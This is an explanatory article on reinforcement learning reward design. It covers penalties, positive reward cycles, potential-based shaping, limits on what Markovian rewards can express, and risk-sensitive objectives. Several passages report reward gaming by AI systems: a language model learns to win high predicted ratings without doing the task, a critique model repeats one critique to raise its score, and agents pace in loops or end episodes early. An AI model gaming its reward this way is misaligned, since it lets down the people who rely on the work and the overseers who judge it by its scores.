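# Learning from negative and non-linear human reward: penalties, risk, and the limits of adding rewards up

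## Background: how an agent adds up rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards, which are numbers that score its behaviour. In the classic setting, a programmer writes the scoring rule in advance, such as +1 for winning a game or −1 for each second a robot spends lost in a maze. People can also do the scoring themselves, by pressing keys as they watch a robot, by speaking to it, or by marking which of two written answers is better. Human reward is the positive or negative feedback a person gives an agent while watching or reviewing what it does. A negative reward is a penalty, which the agent receives only as a number below zero, though the person giving it may think of it as punishment.

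Most learning algorithms add up human reward signals and search for the behaviour that makes the total as large as possible, which works poorly if the teacher meant something else. A string of penalties can make stopping early the best option. When a teacher gives praise as a comment on one step, the agent can increase its total by repeating that step forever. Some values, such as a refusal to gamble with a patient's safety, may be impossible to express as a weighted sum, whatever the weights. The first two failures are easier to understand because they follow from a few definitions and basic arithmetic.

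### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the agent is in some state (a description of its situation) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be its position and battery charge, and its policy might include the rule "return to the dock when the charge falls below 20%".

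Researchers model such a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state after each action, the possible starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. The reward function is usually Markovian, meaning that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If an owner scolds the vacuum cleaner harder the third time it hits the same chair, the reward is not Markovian unless the state includes a count of collisions.

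The return is the sum of all rewards along one course of events, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original size at γ = 0.9, and about 90% at γ = 0.99. An agent with γ near 0 is myopic, meaning that only the next reward affects its choice. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onward, and an optimal policy maximizes this value.

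The choice of γ changes what a teacher has to express. Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that with γ = 1, a reward function as simple as 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step can describe a whole task. The agent can then work out a route, and can find another if something blocks the first. With γ = 0, the reward can only indicate which action is right in each state, so the teacher has to manage the agent's behaviour step by step. However, learning is much easier with γ = 0 because the agent only has to predict the next reward.

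Tasks also differ in whether they end, which determines whether the sign of a reward matters. An episodic task has one or more terminal states, such as a goal or a crash. When the agent reaches one, the episode ends, a new one starts afresh, and later rewards do not count towards the old return. A continuing task never ends, so every later reward can count towards the return from every earlier action, subject to discounting.

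Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using a reward learned from people's judgements, which are often comparisons in which a person marks the better of two answers to the same question. A reward model is the learned function that predicts how highly people would rate a behaviour or an answer. Because these predictions stand in for people's actual ratings, a language model can learn to get high predicted ratings instead of doing the task. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, classes this failure as reward hacking.

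### Three senses of "linear"

A linear sum is a sum of weighted parts. In reinforcement learning, the parts can be time steps, objectives or chance outcomes, and writers who call a reward "non-linear" do not always say which they mean. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the mathematics for all three.

The return adds up rewards over time. A shop worker on an hourly wage earns money the same way. Her eighth hour brings in as much as her first, regardless of how the first seven went. Discounting changes how much each hour counts, but an hour's weight still depends only on when it falls, not on what happened before it.

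A person choosing a flat adds over objectives if they score each flat on rent, commute and daylight, multiply each score by a weight, and pick the flat with the highest total. Under this rule, enough daylight makes up for any commute. Someone with a hard limit on rent doesn't choose this way, because no amount of daylight would make them consider a flat above that limit.

Averaging over chance is also a weighted sum, with probabilities as the weights. Suppose a market trader can rent a covered pitch that reliably brings in 50 pounds a day, or an open one that brings in 110 on dry days and nothing on wet ones, and half the days are wet. The open pitch averages 55, so an ordinary agent takes it. Skalse and Abate use the same odds in a choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing, and remark that it is natural to prefer the sure 5. A trader who needs 40 pounds every evening would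 likewise choose the covered pitch. Her goal is a risk-sensitive objective, which means it depends on the spread or the worst cases of the return.

An agent can be linear in one of these ways without being linear in the others. The cautious trader may still simply add up her takings hour by hour, and the flat-hunter with a rent ceiling need not have any view on gambling. The failures of early stopping and endless repetition come from adding rewards over time, and they can occur without an unusual attitude to risk or a conflict between objectives.

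### What the sign of a reward does

An agent that maximises its return compares totals, so the sign of a reward does not by itself determine whether it encourages or discourages an action. The agent will choose an option that totals −1 if every other option totals −2. Where zero sits on the reward scale matters only if the task can end.

In a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward does not change how policies rank, because it adds the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ), to the value of every state under every policy. The best policy is therefore the same if a teacher who scores from −1 to +1 adds 10 to every score and scores from 9 to 11 instead.

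The shift doesn't change the agent's goal, but it can make learning slower. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why with a loop of three states in which one transition pays 3 and the others pay nothing, an average of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99 the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. All three values share an offset of 100, and a learner that starts from zero has to estimate that offset before it can detect differences of about 1. Naik and colleagues found that standard methods perform much worse after a constant shift, while methods that subtract a running average of the rewards are unaffected.

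When episodes can end, adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the agent's choice, because longer episodes collect the constant more times. Suppose an agent is ten steps from a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives +5, so walking there totals −10 + 5 = −5. There is also an exit one step away, with a further penalty of 3 for leaving, so taking it totals −1 − 3 = −4. With no discounting, the agent takes the exit. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises the totals to +5 for the goal and −3 for the exit, so the agent now walks to the goal, even though the reward for reaching it and the penalty for leaving are unchanged.

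The size of the constant matters as much as its sign. The walk lasts nine steps longer than the exit, so adding c to each step's reward raises the walk's total by 9c relative to the exit's, and the agent switches to the walk once c exceeds 1/9. If c is exactly 1, steps carry no penalty and the agent has no reason to hurry. If c is above 1, every step earns a positive reward, and an agent that is free to wander collects the most reward by never reaching the goal. A designer who wants the agent to walk promptly to the goal therefore has to keep c between 1/9 and 1. This range depends on the length of the route and the penalty for the exit, and a human teacher who presses a key knows neither in these terms.

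Robotics researchers often find that agents learn to end an episode early to avoid further penalties. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) reports that when an agent is penalized while keeping a simulated pendulum upright, ending the episode as soon as possible is a local optimum. It suggests two remedies, an extra penalty on the terminal step or an "alive bonus" for every non-terminal step. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for learning locomotion from human motion, still gives a constant positive reward at each time step to discourage premature termination and keep the total reward above zero.

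A designer can just as easily produce the opposite mistake. In adversarial imitation learning, the agent gets its reward from a second network that scores how closely its behaviour resembles a set of demonstrations, and the designer can choose a formula that makes this reward always positive or always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared the options in small simulated worlds. With positive rewards, the agent failed in every world, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well in worlds where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In GoToDoor, a world with several endings, negative rewards led to shorter episodes and a lower success rate than rewards of mixed sign, because the agent was ending episodes at the wrong door.

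A bias like this can look like skill when it happens to favor the right behavior for the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn rewards, isolates this effect in an environment with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that wrongly assigns a negative reward to everything will do well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version, so good performance in only one version is weak evidence that an algorithm has learned the rewards correctly.

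The same arithmetic applies to language models that reason in steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a step reward equal to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the step is correct. This logarithm is never positive, so if training adds the rewards up, an extra step can never raise the total, and shorter solutions have an advantage whether or not they are correct. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a related problem with a baseline, a reference value that training subtracts from the reward. The baseline penalised responses with more steps more heavily, even when their overall reward was equal. The model drifted towards fewer steps and eventually wrote its whole answer as one very long step, leaving no separate steps to score.

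Penalties can still be a good teaching signal. If reaching the goal is the only way out, a penalty per step is a good way to encourage speed, and it can also make learning faster. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, tested this on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end. They compared a reward of +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, a penalty of 1 for each step, and a combination of both. Under all three, the best behavior is to walk right. But at γ = 0.95, the smallest difference in value between the correct action and the wrong one was about 0.0024 with the goal reward alone and 0.0485 with the step penalty, and the penalty led to faster learning. Sowerby and colleagues give another reason penalties can speed up learning, from a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons. If an agent's estimates all start at zero, rewards of zero give it no guidance,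 so it moves at random until it reaches the goal. With step penalties, every action it has tried looks worse than an untried one, so it explores systematically.

### A cycle that pays better than the goal

The wandering agent in the shifted example follows a simple positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns an agent to where it started with a net gain in reward. The cycles that matter in practice usually come from well-meant encouragement.

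Take a corridor with three places in a row: A, B and Goal. The teacher gives +1 for each step forward and a penalty p for each step back, and reaching Goal ends the episode. The agent stands at B. If it steps forward it receives 1 and the episode is over, so finishing is worth 1. It could also step back to A, pay p, step forward again for +1, and find itself at B two steps after it set out. Call the value of doing this for ever V. The first step back costs p, the step forward is worth γ because it comes one step later, and then the agent faces the same prospect again, discounted twice:

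V = −p + γ + γ²V, which gives V = (γ − p)/(1 − γ²).

With γ = 0.9 and no penalty for stepping back, V = 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74. Pacing back and forth is therefore worth nearly five times as much as arriving, so an agent that learns the highest-value behavior will never arrive.

Pacing stops being worthwhile when V falls below 1, which happens when p exceeds γ + γ² − 1. At γ = 0.9, this threshold is 0.71. With p = 0, pacing is worthwhile only if γ + γ² is greater than 1, so γ must be above about 0.62.

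| γ | Pacing for ever, no penalty | Finishing from B | Penalty per step back above which finishing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | none needed |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 49.75 | 1 | 0.97 |

A bigger reward at the goal can fix this if γ is below 1. The last step needs more than 3.74 extra at γ = 0.9 and more than 48.75 extra at γ = 0.99, so a teacher whose only reward key gives +1 would have to press it at least 4 or 49 more times. At γ = 1, no finite reward is enough. Knox and Stone point out that, without discounting, any loop with a net gain has infinite value, while reaching the goal has finite value because it ends the rewards. They also calculate that a loop averaging 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99 has a value of about 50, which is the case in the bottom row of the table.

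The other solution is to lower γ. At γ = 0.6 the corridor agent goes straight to the goal, but a reward ten steps ahead counts for only about 0.6% of its face value, so the agent nearly ignores rewards at the end of a long task. A real penalty for stepping back would have a smaller drawback, but teachers would have to give it reliably and make it nearly as strong as their praise. Human teachers do create positive reward cycles, as Knox and Stone found when people trained an agent in a maze.

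Models that generate text can also fall into cycles of this sort. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model that writes critiques of answers and earns part of its reward when its critiques resemble those of human reviewers. The first measure of resemblance was recall, the share of the human reviewers' points that the model's critiques covered, and the model learned to produce a large number of critiques. After a change of measure and a longer training run, it began repeating the same critique. Its reward for critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The fix was to add a line to the scoring instructions to check first for repeated arguments. This closes that loop, but there may be others.

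### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a task to guide the agent while it learns. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the best-known case of it going wrong, reported by Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Klassen's slides give a simplified version in which every step carries a penalty of 1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then has a net reward of 2 and a step back has a net reward of −1, so the agent can gain 1 each time it steps forward and back, and can repeat this indefinitely.

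Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that an extra reward must take to be safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any measure of how promising the state looks. For a move from state s to state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this addition if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds for any Φ, though a poor choice may slow the agent's learning.

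The reason is visible if one adds the extra rewards up along a path. Discounting multiplies the extra reward at step t by γᵗ, which turns it into γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ). The next extra reward contains −γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁), so neighbouring terms cancel all the way along. After n steps only the two ends are left:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends at a terminal state, the designer sets the potential of that state to zero and the first term vanishes. If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. In the slides, the same result follows from the equation that defines optimal action values. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides gives the equation for the shaped task, so every action in a state loses the same amount of value and the ranking of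 actions does not change. The same identity holds for every policy, not only the optimal one, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

An agent therefore cannot gain from the extra rewards by going around a loop. This is clear without discounting, because the agent loses on the way down whatever it gained by moving from low potential to high. In Klassen's example, the step back must add −3 to match the +3 for the step forward, so a lap totals −2, just as it did without the extra rewards.

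The corridor shows how this works with discounting. Suppose Φ(Goal) = 0, Φ(B) = −1 and Φ(A) = −1.9, with γ = 0.9. A step from A to B then earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1.9 = 1, and a step from B to Goal earns 0 + 1 = 1, which match the teacher's rewards. A step from B back to A earns 0.9 × (−1.9) + 1 = −0.71. This is the threshold found earlier, so the penalty that makes pacing and finishing worth the same also makes the teacher's rewards potential-based. A single lap from B still gains 0.19 after discounting, but pacing forever is worth 1, the same as walking through the door. Any extra reward for reaching the goal, however small, therefore makes finishing the better choice. With an extra 0.1, finishing is worth 1.1 and pacing is still worth 1.

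The theorem also explains the effect of constant shifts. If every state has the same potential, −c/(1−γ), each step earns an extra c. The theorem allows this potential in a continuing task, so the shift is harmless. In an episodic task, the terminal state must have potential zero, so the last step must earn an extra c/(1−γ) instead of c. This lump sum, which is 10 when c = 1 and γ = 0.9, replaces all the bonuses the agent gives up by stopping. An alive bonus that simply stops at the end omits the lump sum, which is why it can change behaviour.

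Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any extra reward on transitions without the potential-based form changes the best policy for the worse in some tasks. A designer who knows a particular task well may be able to use such a reward there, but cannot rely on it in other tasks.

*SWE-MILE* (2026) applies this idea to software engineering agents, which are language models that edit code over many steps. It rewards the agent with the change in a potential that rises as the agent uncovers relevant files and gets tests to pass. Opening a file a second time earns nothing. The agent loses reward when it breaks a working function and regains it when it repairs the function. For tasks in which the agent writes a whole repository, however, *SWE-MILE* caps the change counted for a single step, with a looser cap on losses than on gains, so gains and losses no longer cancel exactly. In principle,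 an agent could gain reward overall by causing a large break in one step, where the cap limits the penalty, and then repairing it in many small steps that each count in full.

A harder limit applies to human reward. The theorem guarantees that adding potential-based feedback to an underlying reward does not change the best policy, so it assumes that an underlying reward exists. When a person's feedback is the only reward, as in the corridor before the extra 0.1 was added, making it potential-based gives every policy exactly the same value, so the agent learns nothing about which policy to follow.

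## Theory: what a sum of rewards cannot express

A teacher who knew the discount factor could choose a better reward for the agent that paces up and down the corridor. But there are goals that no Markovian reward can express. Skalse and Abate prove this for goals that combine several objectives in any way other than a weighted sum, and for goals that require risk aversion over the total return.

They treat a goal as a ranking of all policies, and count a reward as expressing that goal only if the policies' average returns fall in exactly the same order. The reward has to rank mediocre policies correctly as well as the best one, because in a complex task such as controlling a robot, training rarely finds the best policy and usually finds a mediocre one.

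### Several objectives, one reward

Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicine to two wards, and each ward has its own reward function that gives +1 per delivery. A policy's average return is J₁ from ward 1 and J₂ from ward 2. The hospital needs a rule for ranking policies by these two averages. It could add them up or use only the lower one, which comes from the ward with the worse service.

Theorem 1 applies to any such rule, with any finite number k of rewards. If some Markovian reward produces the same ranking as the rule, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, then there are weights w₁, …, wₖ for which

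R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

produces it too. A designer who has ruled out every weighted sum has therefore ruled out every Markovian reward.

The proof starts by listing, for each policy, how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later occasions. A policy's average return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward, so it is a linear function of the frequencies. The rule takes only J₁, …, Jₖ as input, so a single reward that reproduces it must give equal returns to policies that tie on all of them. A linear function with that property must be a weighted sum of the J's plus a constant. Most of the technical work is in showing that the frequencies policies can produce cover enough of the space for this last step to hold.

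The hospital's second rule, "maximise the minimum", fails the test. Suppose always serving ward 1 gives average returns of 10 and 0, always serving ward 2 gives 0 and 10, and tossing a fair coin before each trip gives 5 and 5. The rule ranks the coin policy first because its minimum is 5 and the others' is 0. A weighted sum scores the three policies at 10w₁, 10w₂ and 5w₁ + 5w₂. The coin policy's score is halfway between the other two, so no choice of weights can put it above both.

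Skalse and Abate explain the failure with an agent that chooses between one unit of the first reward and one unit of the second. If it has already collected more of the first, it should take the second, so its best choice depends on the past. But a Markovian reward always has a best policy that is stationary, meaning its choices depend only on the current state. Skalse and Abate offer this as intuition, not as the proof, and it fits best if the hospital wants balance within each day. For averages over many days, the coin policy balances the wards without memory, and a single reward still can't rank it first.

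Lexicographic priority, in which a second objective only breaks ties on the first, cannot be expressed as a weighted sum for a different reason. If the hospital ranks policies by safety and then by speed, a fast, careless policy might score 0 for safety and 1 for speed, while a slow policy that is only occasionally careful scores some tiny amount ε for safety and 0 for speed. The slow policy ranks higher because it is safer. With a weight of w on safety and 1 on speed, however, the slow policy scores wε and the fast one scores 1, so the order reverses when ε is below 1/w. This can happen for any finite w. If the agent could choose only among a finite number of policies, a large enough weight would work, because the smallest nonzero difference in safety would have a fixed size. Policies that act at random can make that difference arbitrarily small.

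Skalse and Abate also show that a sum of rewards cannot express "reach a threshold first", the rule that the flat-hunter with a rent ceiling follows, except in trivial cases. Only the first objective counts below the threshold and only the second counts above it, whereas a weighted sum trades the two at the same rate everywhere. An example of a trivial case is when every policy reaches the threshold, so the second reward alone gives the right ranking.

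The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result about groups of people in 1955. Suppose each member of a group, and the group as a whole, has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. If the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Theorem 1, the members are reward functions and the outcomes are trajectories, or complete courses of events. Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and allowed every possible gamble over them. But an agent can face infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the gambles. Harsanyi's theorem can fail under those conditions, so Skalse and Abate needed a new proof. The parallel is closest when each reward function comes from a different person. If several teachers reward the same agent and want it to protect whichever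 of them it serves worst, no single Markovian reward will rank policies that way unless the same teacher is always served worst.

### One objective, valued unevenly

The cautious market trader has only one objective, money, but an extra pound matters less to her on a good day than on a bad one. Economists model such caution with a concave utility, such as the square root, where each extra unit adds less than the one before. Could a designer replace the reward with a new one whose return is the square root of the original return?

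Suppose an agent earns 0 or 1 at each of two steps, with no discounting, and the objective is the square root of the total. Earning 1 at the second step should then add 1 to the objective if the agent earned 0 at the first step, but only about 0.41 if it earned 1, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. A Markovian reward must be the same in both cases unless the state includes what the agent earned at the first step.

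Theorem 2 makes this general. Write G₁ and G₂ for the returns of two rewards, and let γ be at least 0.5. If both rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, then

G₁ = a + bG₂

for some number a and some positive b. The second return is only a shifted and rescaled copy of the first. Taking a square root doesn't change the order of the trajectories, so a reward whose return was the square root of the old one would meet the theorem's condition. It would then have to be a straight-line function of the old return, which a square root is not. The same argument excludes the exponential, logarithmic and quadratic utilities that economists commonly use.

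The condition on γ ensures that returns have no gaps. If one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, a trajectory's return is the sum of some selection from 1, γ, γ², and so on. At γ = 0.5, selections from 1, ½, ¼ and so on can add up to any number between 0 and 2, as binary digits do. At γ = 0.4, the return is at least 1 if the first step is rewarded and at most 0.67 if it isn't, so no return falls in between. Without gaps, the ranking contains enough exact ties to fix every reward up to a shift and a scale. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem needs this condition, but it excludes few practical cases, since γ is typically at least 0.9.

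A more important limit is that the theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, including those the environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state reveals everything that came before. A designer can then adjust the later rewards to make the total any function of the trajectory. One-shot tasks are the simplest trees. If the trader chooses a pitch for a single day, the designer can give the agent a reward of √50, or about 7.07, for the covered pitch, and √110 or nothing for the open one, for an average of 5.24, so the agent takes the covered pitch. A designer can likewise apply a concave function to the score of a single written answer.

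Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because the designer must know the environment in detail to build such a reward, and the reward may produce different behaviour in a different environment. That objection is strong for a robot in an unfamiliar building but weak for one-shot tasks, where the designer only has to transform an existing score.

### Asking for less than a full ranking

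A teacher who wants one particular behaviour has a much easier problem. For any deterministic stationary policy, some Markovian reward makes that policy the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate's construction uses only penalties, giving 0 for the prescribed action in each state and −1 for any other. No reward is above zero, so there is no positive reward cycle. However, the teacher must already know the right action in every state, and the penalties don't distinguish worse mistakes from lesser ones.

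Rewards can also fail to express a task that allows several behaviours. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a designer who uses rewards to teach an agent to "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where north, south, east and west are all acceptable. If all four policies are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every square, so an agent that turns at each square is also optimal, which the designer did not want. By a similar argument, no Markovian reward makes an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors the only optimal policy.

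These cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each condition, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some sets had no reward that made exactly the acceptable policies optimal. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. It was higher when the acceptable policies only had to beat all the others, without also having to tie with each other.

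The same work gives an algorithm that finds a suitable reward, or establishes that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm sets up linear inequalities that require each acceptable policy to beat every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time, it produced a reward that quickly taught the agent extreme caution near the fire. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire did not quite produce the same behaviour. The algorithm needs rewards that can take any numerical value. If rewards must come from a finite list, which is closer to the situation of a person with a few feedback keys, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

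The designer of a reward also needs to know which environment the agent will act in. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate find the same pattern in what they call modal tasks, such as "always be able to return to the start", which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. In a known building, a designer can list the rooms with no way back and penalise the agent for entering them. That list is wrong for another building, and no ordinary reward expresses the instruction in every building.

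### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton named the reward hypothesis, the claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the average of a summed, single-number reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) goes further and proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence, including perception, language and social skill, without a separate formulation for each.

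In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply that a single number is the wrong foundation. They dispute a passage in which Silver and colleagues prefer general methods based on one cumulative reward and regard methods for several objectives or for risk as solutions to special cases. In the quoted passage, Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and also risk-averse utilities. Theorem 1 supports the first claim, but it also shows that a single reward can represent no other combinations. Theorem 2 contradicts the second, except in cases such as one-shot tasks or states that record the past. Neither theorem refutes the larger claim about intelligence, because an agent might learn to see and speak while maximising a reward that expresses its designer's goals badly.

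*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done. It proves that a Markovian reward, with a discount factor that may vary from one event to another, can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

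| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two gambles are comparable, even if only as equals | "Be just and merciful", with no view on how they compare |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third one never reverses their order | Keep the average number of accidents below a limit |
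| Continuity | Between a better and a worse outcome, some gamble is exactly as good as a middling one | Put safety before everything else |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor | Maximise the square root of the total |

The first four conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that preferences can be represented by an average utility exactly when they meet these conditions. Ordinary constraints break one of them, independence. Suppose a courier firm wants as many deliveries as possible with an average of at most one accident a year. Plan A brings 10 deliveries a day and one accident a year, and plan B brings 20 deliveries a day and two accidents a year, so the firm chooses A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the chosen plan goes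 ahead or the vans stay parked. Plan B then averages 10 deliveries a day and one accident a year, which is within the limit, while plan A averages only 5 deliveries a day, so the firm now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues show the same kind of reversal in an environment with two actions and four possible histories.

Bowling and colleagues also use their conditions to sort the counterexamples of Abel and colleagues. Some involve a preference between policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude these by assumption, since both policies lead to the same events. A task in which the agent must take different actions in two states breaks temporal γ-indifference, because the action in one state reverses which action is better in the other. Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people are often irrational by saying that having a goal is separate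 from how well someone pursues it. This defends the theorem against this objection but leaves open whether the goals people want to teach meet the five conditions.

Later work mostly disputes the conditions rather than the mathematics. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that completeness excludes goals whose values have no common measure, and that independence excludes risk-sensitive objectives. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that having many drives is not itself the problem. If an animal's need for water outweighs its need for food only on hot days, the state can include the temperature. The difficulty comes from drives that act as minimum requirements, because body temperature and blood sugar have lethal limits. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a set limit resembles the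 courier firm. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats Abel and colleagues' result as a limit on one way of writing down goals, so other ways may still work.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out what happens without continuity. It adds an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. The agent then needs two numbers, which it compares in order. In the paper's four-step example, the agent first compares the probability of staying safe and considers the reward only if those probabilities are equal. It gives up a large reward when a safer route exists, and collects it when both routes are equally risky. Optimal policies under this scheme keep many convenient properties of ordinary ones, which the paper shows is not true under constraints on averages. But two real actions seldom carry exactly the same risk,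 so the second number may hardly ever affect what the agent does.

### Adding memory to the state

The square-root goal meets the first four of Bowling and colleagues' conditions and breaks only the fifth, so it can be repaired by adding information to the state. If the state includes the running total y, the agent can receive a reward of √(y + x) − √y when it earns x. When these rewards are summed, the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, leaving the square root of the final total. The first unit adds 1 and the second adds 0.41, as the goal requires. The reward is Markovian again because the state now contains the part of the past it depends on. With discounting, the state must also record how much time has passed.

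Bowling and colleagues describe a case in which memory changes the best behaviour. The agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1, and its score is the average total minus a penalty for variance. If 0 and 1 are equally likely at the first step, always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, so this policy scores higher when the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance. The agent can follow it only if its state records the first number.

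Even with memory, a single reward still cannot rank policies by the smaller of two average returns, or by an average minus a variance penalty, because Theorem 1 also holds in the enlarged environment. Memory does let designers reward balance within a single run. For example, the hospital could reward its robot each evening according to the smaller of that day's two delivery counts. This goal differs from balancing the averages. A robot that tosses a coin every morning and serves only the winning ward all day has perfectly balanced averages, but it would receive no reward on any day. For goals about averages that no single reward can express, designers need specialised algorithms. Skalse and Abate note that these already exist for several of the objectives they study.

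In many tasks, the reward depends on only a small part of the past. A reward machine has a finite number of nodes, moves between them as events occur, and gives a reward that depends on the current node. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) uses a treasure hunt as an example. An agent that finds the map and goes straight to a jeweller receives 60 for selling it, and then receives nothing for visiting a second jeweller. If the agent hires a guide and collects the treasure first, it receives 35 from the jeweller, after earlier rewards of 10, 25 and 90. Combining the machine with the environment creates a state for each pair of environment state and node. Rens and Raskin prove that this leaves every policy's average return unchanged, so standard learning methods work on the combined system.

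A larger problem is that keeping track of past events multiplies the number of states. To scold a robot vacuum cleaner harder from its third collision onwards, the owner needs a machine with three nodes, which turns 1,000 states into 3,000. That is manageable, but a full record of events grows too fast to manage. With ten possible events per step, there are ten billion different histories of ten steps. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning.

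Someone also has to supply the machine, or the agent has to learn it. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) uses an algorithm that learns the machine through repeated queries about which rewards follow a given sequence of events. The maximum number of queries grows with the square of the number of nodes. To answer one, the agent has to make the sequence happen, even though its actions have uncertain effects, and it must be able to reset the environment between attempts. The method also assumes that the agent already knows how its actions change the environment. If the learned machine performs worse than an expert expects, the agent acts at random until it finds a mistake. This is harmless in a simulated treasure hunt, but it could be dangerous in the paper's own example of a reward that depends on history, the emergency shutdown of a nuclear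 power plant, where operators must carry out the steps in a fixed order to avoid a disaster.

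## Theory and simulation: objectives that weigh losses and risk

Outside special cases such as one-shot tasks, no Markovian reward can make an agent that maximises average return cautious about its total reward. A designer who wants caution can instead keep the reward and have the agent maximise a risk-sensitive objective. Researchers use several such objectives, and they lead to different choices even on a simple gamble.

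### One gamble under different objectives

A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an agent values as much as the gamble. In the earlier choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing, an agent gambles if the certainty equivalent is above 5. For an agent that maximises the average, the certainty equivalent is 5.5.

Exponential utility converts a return of x into

U(x) = 1 − exp(−αx),

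and the agent maximises the average of U. The number α is positive and sets the degree of risk aversion. Skalse and Abate print the formula without the minus sign in the exponent, which would make a higher return worse. At α = 0.1, winning 11 has a utility of 0.667 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. The average, 0.334, is also the utility of a sure 4.06, so the agent takes the sure 5. At α = 0.01 the curve is almost straight, the certainty equivalent rises to 5.35, and the agent gambles. The switch comes at an α of about 0.033.

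An agent with square-root utility is more cautious here, with a certainty equivalent of 2.75. The square root belongs to a family of utilities that also includes the logarithm. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, an agent with logarithmic utility refuses any gamble that might leave it with nothing, however large the prize.

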